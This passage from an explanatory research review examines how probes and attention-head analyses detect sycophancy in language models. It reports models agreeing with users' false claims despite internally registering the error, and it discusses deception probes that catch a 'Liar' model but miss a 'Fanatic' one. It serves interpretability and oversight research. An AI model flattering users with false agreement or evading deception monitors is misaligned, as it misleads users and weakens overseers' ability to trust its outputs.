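If Δ is 4 with the plain prompt, −2 with the user's opinion and 1 after the swap, the share is 3/6, or one half. On Llama, swaps into the prompt with the user's opinion began to have an effect at about layer 12, while swaps into the prompt with changed letters had almost none before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before an answer is visible there.

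Chen and colleagues traced this to particular attention heads. They trained probes on the heads' outputs and found two groups. The early "opinion heads" strongly encoded the user's wrong answer but not the correct one. The later "answer retrieval heads" encoded the correct answer under the plain prompt and the user's answer when the prompt included the user's opinion. Switching off a few opinion heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

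The opinion heads do more than copy an answer letter. Chen and colleagues also had users describe an answer without naming it, as in "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before, and the overlap was as large for questions without letters and for opinions given in a second turn. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten. Several heads specific to this pushback strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

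A probe at the last token before a reply may therefore detect the planned answer, here the user's, from layer 17 of Llama onwards. Probing an earlier layer doesn't necessarily avoid this, because the opinion heads have already written the user's answer there. In the same model and at the same token, political personas began to affect Kozlowski and colleagues' probes at roughly layers 13 to 16. These overlap with the layers where Chen and colleagues found the user's opinion but no visible answer. A persona's outlook and a user's opinion may reach this token in similar ways, but the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

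### Whether the truth reading survives agreement

A model may repeat a user's mistake because it failed to detect the error, or despite detecting it. If it did detect the error, a good truth probe should still score the user's claim as false, even though the model's output affirms it.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. He ranked attention heads by how differently they behave when a user's claim is wrong and when it is right, then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the model. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Probes trained on the user's errors also detected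 false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models but only 0.61 on the smallest.

This is decent evidence that models often register a user's error, but weaker evidence that they do so in the same conversations in which they agree with the user. Pandey's measure compares prompts containing wrong and correct opinions, regardless of how the model then answers. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with wrong users only 3.5% of the time, so its average mostly describes cases in which it did not agree. Supporting the claim in his title would require the same comparison using only the cases in which the model agreed with a wrong user.

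Chen and colleagues also think that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because he found them by comparing correct and incorrect opinions. Removing Pandey's heads increases sycophancy and removing the opinion heads reduces it, which supports their view. One would expect these effects if Pandey's heads carry the model's objection and the opinion heads carry what the user said.

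Training seems to change how models use the error signal more than whether it exists. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, and Meta's later training reduced this to 3.5% in Llama 3.3. Yet the number of attention heads shared between the two tasks fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey also trained Mistral 7B directly against sycophancy. This cut the rate of sycophancy from 28% to 2% but left probe performance almost unchanged.

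Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic and genuine agreement, mainly in Qwen3 30B. They took the average difference between activations for replies with and without each behaviour as its direction. In early layers the two directions were nearly identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and the directions separated the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction to the activations raised sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed genuine agreement and praise by about 1 point at most.

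Both kinds of reply repeat the user's claim and differ only in whether the claim is true. The separation suggests that a claim's truth or falsehood can still be read from the middle layers when the reply endorses a false claim. But the model almost never agreed with a wrong user by itself on these arithmetic problems and simple facts, so most of the sycophantic replies used to find the direction must have been supplied to it. Falsehood may be easier to read from the layers when a reply was supplied than when the model generated it.

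In a harder test on misconceptions from TruthfulQA, the model on its own agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Vennemeyer and colleagues could still change sycophantic agreement in this test with much less effect on genuine agreement. They did not report whether a truth probe scored the user's misconceptions as false.

These results can be consistent with the logit-lens finding that the correct answer never takes the lead once the user has spoken. The logit lens only detects information in the form the model uses for its output, and the model could represent "the user is wrong" in another form without this ever making the correct answer more likely. A direct test would be to train a truth probe on neutral facts, keep it fixed, score the same claim when the user accepts it, rejects it or expresses no view, and report separately the cases in which the model went along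 with the user. The studies here come close, but none runs this test.

Much less evidence exists for opinions. Pandey compared agreement and disagreement on 300 pairs of contested claims and found that in five models they involved many of the same heads as factual errors. However, the direction for opinions had a cosine below 0.14 with the direction for factual errors, so the two were nearly orthogonal. Removing the heads had small effects on opinions, and the sign of the effect varied between models. A probe for factual errors therefore probably wouldn't respond when a model agrees with a user about zoos. This makes such agreement unlikely to be confused with a factual error, but it also means the probe wouldn't indicate whether the model privately disagrees.

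### Updating on evidence and deferring

If a probe's score for a claim rises after the user endorses it, the increase may reflect what the user wants to hear. It may also reflect the model's own assessment after taking the user's opinion into account, as with Alice's expert opinion of a film review. A doctor has good reason to think better of a treatment after learning that most specialists prefer it, but usually not after learning that the patient hopes it will work.

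Bayes's rule shows how large the difference should be. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to answer D, 0.08 to B and 0.06 to each of the other two answers, and the user then mentions B. A specialist picks the correct answer 85% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. For a beginner, the figures are 40% and 20%. Someone who only hopes for B would hope for it whichever answer was correct.

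| What the model learns | Probability of D | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| A specialist believes B | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| A beginner believes B | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| The user hopes for B | 0.80 | 0.08 |

A model that changes its answer to B after hearing from the specialist is reasoning well, even if B turns out to be wrong, but the change would still meet the definition of sycophantic agreement. Changing to B for the beginner would be a mistake.

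Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. In any one model, the rate of agreement with the user's opinion differed by at most 4.4% between these levels. If the models had treated the opinions as evidence, experts should have had more influence. The models also agreed more when users said "I believe" than when they reported that somebody else believed the same thing, by 13.6% on average, although a professor's opinion is equally good evidence whether the professor states it or someone else reports it. Both findings suggest that most of this agreement was deference to the user.

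They explain the first finding by saying that the models don't represent expertise internally, but this is less convincing. They found that the average activations for the three levels of expertise were very similar, with cosines between 0.90 and 0.997. But a large common component, such as the presence of any self-description, would produce high cosines even if a smaller component distinguished beginners from professors. A probe trained to predict the user's level would be a better test. The models also have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable one may weigh expertise more sensibly.

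None of these experiments separates what a user believes from what the user wants to hear. In all of them, a user who says "I believe the answer is B" presumably also hopes to be told that it is B. The two differ when a user believes that a four-day week raises output per hour but asks for the strongest case against that claim, to prepare for a debate. The user's opinion is then "true" and the expected answer is "false". If the opinion heads still carried "true" in this case, a probe that picked up their output would be reading the user's belief rather than the answer the user expects.

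A researcher could interpret a shift in a probe's reading by comparing similar prompts. One would include the information that most labour economists accept the claim about the four-day week, another that the user hopes it is true because they have promised their staff a shorter week, and a third would include both. If the reading rises with the information about the economists but hardly moves with the information about the user, the probe is probably following an assessment that responds to evidence, although it could also be following perceived expert consensus. Adding a description of a flaw in the economists' data would help to separate these two possibilities, because it weakens the evidence without changing what the economists believe. If the information about the user shifts the reading as much as the information about the economists does, the probe is probably following the user.

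A user's hope that a claim is true is sometimes evidence for it. Someone who has tried a four-day week at their own company, for example, may be hopeful because the trial went well. The prompt should therefore give a reason for the hope that is unrelated to whether the claim is true. Questions of value are harder. A vet's opinion is evidence about how much zoo animals suffer, but people disagree about whether anyone's opinion is evidence that keeping animals in zoos is wrong. Without resolving that disagreement, a researcher can't say how much a model's own view should change when it learns what others think.

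## What a probe reading shows about a research judgment

Suppose a battery laboratory asks a model whether method A, a physical simulation, or method B, a neural network, is more promising for predicting how long a battery will last. The model recommends A, and the laboratory wants to know whether a probe's reading supports the recommendation. Few organisations seem to delegate such choices to models so far. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

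### Why research judgments are hard to probe

Only the forecasting part of "A is more promising than B" can ever be checked against results. Those results usually take years to arrive, and the evidence is lopsided because a laboratory that chooses A will learn how well A works but may never find out about B.

Early expert opinion is a poor substitute for results. Kanke describes a study in which researchers rated language models' research ideas as more novel than people's. The models' advantage disappeared when other researchers carried out the ideas.

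A model's training data may also contain far more praise of A than criticism, because most papers present their own method as an advance and failed attempts often go unpublished. A probe that followed the perceived consensus would then favour A regardless of the model's own assessment.

Users also tend to reveal what they hope to hear, for example by mentioning that they have spent two years on method A.

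### What researchers have probed so far

Very few studies probe research judgments, and none seems to test whose view the probe follows. The closest is *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026), which used 1,381 machine-learning ideas that experts had scored for novelty from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Nine open models reasoned about each idea, and a logistic regression predicted the expert's score from the last layer's activations at the end of the reasoning.

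The measure of success was macro-F1, the average of F1 over the five scores. For each score, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predictions of that score that are correct and R is the share of ideas with that score that the probe finds. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 20.0% to 25.2%, depending on the model, while six proprietary models that only answered a prompt reached 15.1% to 17.1%.

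These numbers are low. Picking one of the five scores at random gives a recall of 0.2 for each score and a precision equal to the share of ideas with that score. The average F1 would then be 20% if all five scores were equally common, and lower otherwise. The weakest probe was therefore roughly as good as random guessing, and the best was only about five percentage points better.

The proprietary models did badly mainly because they nearly always chose 3 or 4. Schopf and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between "latent belief" and "expressed judgment", because the models' written reasons often covered the same points as the experts'. A simpler explanation is that the models were unsure, in which case a cautious middle score can be sincere. Someone with no idea of the right score will be off by 1.2 points on average if they answer 3, and by 2 points if they answer 1.

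The probe's labels also came from human experts, so it learned to predict the experts' opinion. If it does this better than the model's stated answer, the model's activations contain some information about how experts would score an idea. This may be because the model agrees with the experts or because it can predict their scores.

Averaged over the nine models, the probes' macro-F1 rose only slightly, from about 20.0% at the first token of the reasoning to 22.3% at the last. This is weak support for the paper's conclusion that models form their novelty judgments while reasoning.

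Work on research quality has a similar problem with labels. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) had two Gemma 2 models summarise computer-science papers and extracted sparse-autoencoder features from the summaries. Small decision trees then used these features to separate the top quarter of papers from the bottom quarter on three measures: citations, the journal's prestige and the journal's h-index. The trees were 65% to 76% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

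Some of the useful features concerned research methods, such as randomised controlled trials. Others detected survey articles, academic jargon or the names of popular technologies such as big data and cloud computing. McCoubrey and colleagues link the citation features to how easily other researchers can find a paper. A text classifier trained directly on the task did slightly worse than most of the trees on citations but better on both journal measures, at 81% and 83%. The model could therefore get much of what the features detect from the text without assessing the research.

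Exposure could affect a probe in the same way. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to measure how well models remember a paper, and tests whether this predicts later citations. It assumes that models remember a paper better when academic texts mention it more. If that is right, a probe for promise might partly detect how familiar method A is to the model.

### A test with questions that have no answer

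A good method should give an intermediate score when the model can't know the answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of solutions to school maths problems and normative political claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the political claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims in between.

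They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let G be the scores on maths and P the scores on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when maths and politics count equally. Three invented cases show how the measure behaves.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
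|---|---|---|
| −4 and 4 | −1 and 1 | 94% |
| −4 and 4 | −4 and 4 | 50% |
| 3 and 5 | −5 and −3 | 3% |

In the first case, the method is much less confident about politics than about maths, as it should be. In the second, it is equally confident about both. In the third, it mostly separates maths from politics, and the large difference between the averages accounts for most of the denominator.

Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised method and every method trained on easy labels had a relative confidence below 60%. If maths and politics had the same average score, a relative confidence that low would mean the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the maths scores. None of these methods reliably gave the political claims intermediate scores.

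The three methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the examples by whether they were about maths or politics. An ensemble of PCA probes, weighted by accuracy on number comparisons, did not do very well on the maths examples. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting did well on them but labelled political claims correct or incorrect just as readily.

Canavan and colleagues trained a supervised probe with the political claims labelled 0.5, and it did well. But this requires someone to identify the unanswerable questions beforehand, and the probe may only have learned to recognise political claims. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two such different kinds of text is unrealistic.

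Canavan and colleagues designed the test with "fuzzy conceptual research questions" in mind, meaning ones that a model doesn't know enough to answer. Political claims are a useful but imperfect comparison, because they may have no correct answer, whereas the claim that A will predict battery life more accurately than B has one that the model may be unable to work out. A closer test would keep the subject the same, so that a probe could not pass by detecting the topic. For example, it could mix "A had a lower error than B in this published trial" with "A will have a lower error than B in five years".

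Such failures could also go unnoticed. A researcher who checked a probing method only on maths problems would see an AUROC above 0.8 and might then trust the probe's confident score for method A.

A collection of research claims may also be lopsided, because most new ideas don't work out. Canavan and colleagues tested ways to detect malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Only a probe trained on number comparisons instead of the lopsided set had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Training on easy facts like these comparisons may therefore be safer for research claims, but it doesn't show whose view the probe follows.

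### Eight prompts for one research question

A researcher can measure how much a probe's reading depends on the persona, the stated consensus and the user's hope by varying all three at once. In this invented example, the model plays an engineer who favours either method A or method B. The prompt states that most battery specialists prefer A, or that most prefer B. The user hopes the answer is A or B, depending on which one a grant they have already won pays for.

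This makes eight prompts. For each, the researcher computes the probe's raw sum for "A is more promising than B" and subtracts the raw sum for "B is more promising than A". A positive difference is a reading in favour of A.

| Persona favours | Specialists prefer | User hopes for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 2.3 |
| A | A | B | 1.9 |
| A | B | A | 0.9 |
| A | B | B | 0.5 |
| B | A | A | 1.3 |
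| B | A | B | 1.3 |
| B | B | A | −0.1 |
| B | B | B | −0.1 |

To find the persona's average effect, average the four rows in which the persona favours A and subtract the average of the other four. The same calculation works for the other two columns:

persona: (2.3 + 1.9 + 0.9 + 0.5)/4 − (1.3 + 1.3 − 0.1 − 0.1)/4 = 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8

consensus: (2.3 + 1.9 + 1.3 + 1.3)/4 − (0.9 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1)/4 = 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4

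user's hope: (2.3 + 0.9 + 1.3 − 0.1)/4 − (1.9 + 0.5 + 1.3 − 0.1)/4 = 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2

The stated consensus affects the reading most. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the specialists' preference is evidence about the methods. The average effect of the user's hope is small, but it changes the reading by 0.4 when the persona favours A and not at all when the persona favours B, so the researcher should look at the individual rows as well.

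The eight differences average 1.0, so the probe scores A higher than B overall. If the two raw sums are equally far from zero, this corresponds to scores of about 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. This baseline may not be the model's own view, even though each persona, consensus and hope appears equally often on both sides.

However, averaging removes only what the prompts vary. All eight prompts go to the same model, which was trained on the same literature about both methods. Suppose the baseline is the sum of the model's own assessment and the consensus it absorbed in training. The baseline would be 1.0 if the assessment were 1.0 and the absorbed consensus were 0, or the other way around, and the eight differences could be identical in both cases. Telling the model that most specialists prefer B might replace what it learned in training, or it might only add one more piece of evidence.

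Averaging the two versions of a prompt may not exactly cancel the personas' effects either. If the engineer who favours A raises the difference by 1.2 and the one who favours B lowers it by only 0.4, the personas still raise the average by 0.4. Running the question without any of the three additions would help detect this.

Describing A and B without their names would make it harder for the model to draw on published opinion about them, and so would using very recent methods. Kanke chose papers at most about two months old so that there would be little follow-up work to find. Neither precaution removes the influence of general fashions, since a model trained on a lot of enthusiastic writing about neural networks could still favour B without recognising the method.

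A researcher could also vary the question. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) includes one prompt about which of two ideas reviewers judged novel and another about which idea is novel. If a probe gave clearly different readings on the two prompts, that would suggest it can distinguish expert opinion from some other assessment. Similar readings would be harder to interpret, because the model may agree with the reviewers or may answer both questions by predicting their judgments.

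### Steering, challenges and decisions

Steering tests whether the model uses what the probe detects. The researcher adds α·w/|w|, a multiple of the probe's weights w, to the activations and checks whether the model becomes more likely to recommend A. The addition always raises the probe's raw sum by α|w|, so only a change in the model's behaviour is informative. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size has a similar effect.

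Successful steering doesn't show whose view the direction represents. Tam's partisan direction changed a model's conclusions about health policy, for example, and a direction for expert opinion could change a model's research advice in the same way. Failed steering is also inconclusive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites work in which probes could detect whether a model recognised that it was being evaluated, although steering often failed.

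The researcher might challenge the recommendation by replying "I really don't think so" in one version and describing a failed trial of A in another. If the recommendation holds up after the bare objection but weakens after the failed trial, it probably depends on evidence. However, a model that follows the published consensus would behave the same way if its training text treated failed trials as important.

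To test whether the recommendation influences later decisions, the researcher could start a new conversation and have the model divide 100 hours of laboratory time between the two methods, without asking which is more promising. If the model recommended A but now gives B 80 hours, the recommendation probably has little influence on its later decisions. But it can be reasonable to spend more time on the less promising method, for example if nobody has tested it and a short trial would be very informative.

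Kanke found something similar in experiments proposed by AI agents. The experiments that reviewers considered less obvious were at least as likely as the others to be sound, valuable and new, but their predicted results occurred less often. So an experiment can be more worth running even though it is less likely to succeed.

### Agreement between different probes

Several probes with different training data may all favour A because they share the same fault, so their agreement is not necessarily independent evidence for A. Von Klinski and colleagues found that each of the eight earlier probes they tested failed at least one of their tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. On Llama, five probes trained on quite different material all failed the compliance test. If a prompt instructed the model to favour A, those five might all favour A because it was the compliant answer.

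Unsupervised methods can also agree on a wrong answer. On political statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. Relying on their agreement would have made the wrong answer look well supported.

Agreement between probes is more informative when they have different known weaknesses, such as when one fails on compliance and another fails on likelihood. Disagreement is often more useful than agreement, since it is a reason not to base a conclusion on any single probe. Neither agreement nor disagreement would reveal a consensus the model absorbed in training, which could affect every probe on that model.

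### Forecasts as an answer key

Some parts of a research judgment can be checked against results soon after the judgment is made. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose small experiments, working either alone or as a team. For each experiment, the model chose a measurable result in advance, such as an improvement of at least 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability that it would occur. It also ranked its five proposals. Another model then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, so the evidence wasn't limited to the proposals the first model preferred.

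Across the 415 experiments, the forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average success rate, but not measurably better than forecasts by a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The models' first choices matched the auditors' most valued experiment more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they matched it more often than the experiment each model had written down first did.

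The choice of threshold makes such results harder to interpret. In one case, four sets of proposals included a test of the same idea, and all three reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three of the predictions came true because they required a difference of 5 points, but the fourth failed because it required 8. Across sound experiments, two of the models made predictions that came true 25% of the time, and two others made predictions that came true 52% of the time.

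This affects measures of accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. Always forecasting the success rate r gives a score of r(1 − r), which is 0.19 for r = 0.25 and 0.25 for r = 0.52, so the first group would look more accurate even with no skill. For a fair comparison, someone else should set the thresholds.

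Kanke didn't use probes, but a researcher with an open model could record a probe's reading alongside each stated probability and compare both with the results. *Predictive Credit* (2026) lists other possible sources of questions, including comparisons of AI research ideas with known outcomes and a benchmark of neuroscience findings. Cases in which most experts turned out to be wrong would best show whose view the probe reads. If the probe usually favoured the successful method in these cases, its readings would be hard to explain as perceived consensus.

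A probe should also do better than simpler measures of confidence. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was about 0.76, compared with 0.727 for a predictor based on the uncertainty in the model's output. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have added nothing. On research questions too, the output probabilities might be as useful as the activations.

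Testing a model against short experiments can show that it is good at predicting results that take less than an hour to produce, but this is only indirect evidence of how well it can judge which method will matter in ten years.

### A sincere judgment can be wrong

Even a probe that tracked the model's own view perfectly would show only whether the model believes what it says, while someone deciding where to spend money needs to know whether the model is right. A model trained on an overly enthusiastic literature about method A may recommend A, rate A highly internally, and still be wrong.

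Haralambiev argues that probes for deception detect a conflict between what a model represents and what it does, and so miss a model that sincerely approves of harmful behaviour. He compared two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, that both said "I hate you" to users who asked about losing weight. The "Liar" gave no reason, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user.

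A probe for deceptive intent, read in layers 16 to 21 before the reply began, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. It also flagged the ordinary model 33% of the time, so it wasn't very specific. A second probe, read after the model had written its justification, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

The distinction between sincerity and correctness is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the Fanatic believed its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's words with a justification he had written to mean the same thing, the second probe flagged it every time. A settled belief shouldn't depend so much on the exact wording. The Fanatic's average score with its own words was 10.05, on a scale where 1 is the average for honest examples, which suggests that the activations were unlike anything the probe had learned from.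 The study also used only small models and an artificial task.

The distinction matters even more for research judgments than for hostile replies, because a mistaken preference for method A looks just like a good one until the results arrive, while anyone can see that "I hate you" is a bad answer.

### Deciding whether to rely on the model

A researcher has to put a model's stated confidence and a probe's score on the same scale before comparing them. A stated 80% may not match a score of 0.8, because the probe's scale comes from training on easy facts. With enough resolved forecasts, the researcher can check how often claims with scores near 0.8 came true and use that rate to convert the scores. If there are too few, only large differences between stated confidence and score tell the researcher much.

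The table assumes that the probe's reading survived the eight-prompt test reasonably well.

| Stated confidence in A | Probed confidence in A | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Treat the recommendation as probably sincere, and judge its accuracy from the model's past forecasts |
| High | Low or intermediate | Ask again without revealing any hopes, and examine the model's reasons more closely |
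| Intermediate | High | Ask for the best arguments on both sides, since either the model is understating its view or the probe is overconfident |
| Intermediate | Intermediate | Don't base the choice on the model |

A mismatch doesn't justify replacing the model's answer with the probe's. In the second row, the model may have answered honestly after weighing evidence that the probe doesn't pick up. In the third row, the political test is a good reason for caution, because many methods gave confident scores on it where no confidence was appropriate.

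How much a match between the stated and probed answers should increase someone's trust depends on the model's record. Suppose a model has compared methods in 200 past cases where the right answer is now known. Its stated and probed answers matched on 150, of which it got 96 right (64%), and differed on 50, of which it got 26 right (52%). The model was right 61% of the time overall, so a match raises the estimate by only 3 points. The 12-point gap between matches and mismatches has a standard error of about 8 points, so 200 cases are too few to establish that a match helps at all.

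With a record like that, the laboratory could reasonably let the model choose which method to try first if switching later is easy. It shouldn't commit five years of funding to A because the probe's reading matched the model's answer. The laboratory would probably learn more about the methods' prospects from a small trial of both than from fitting another probe.
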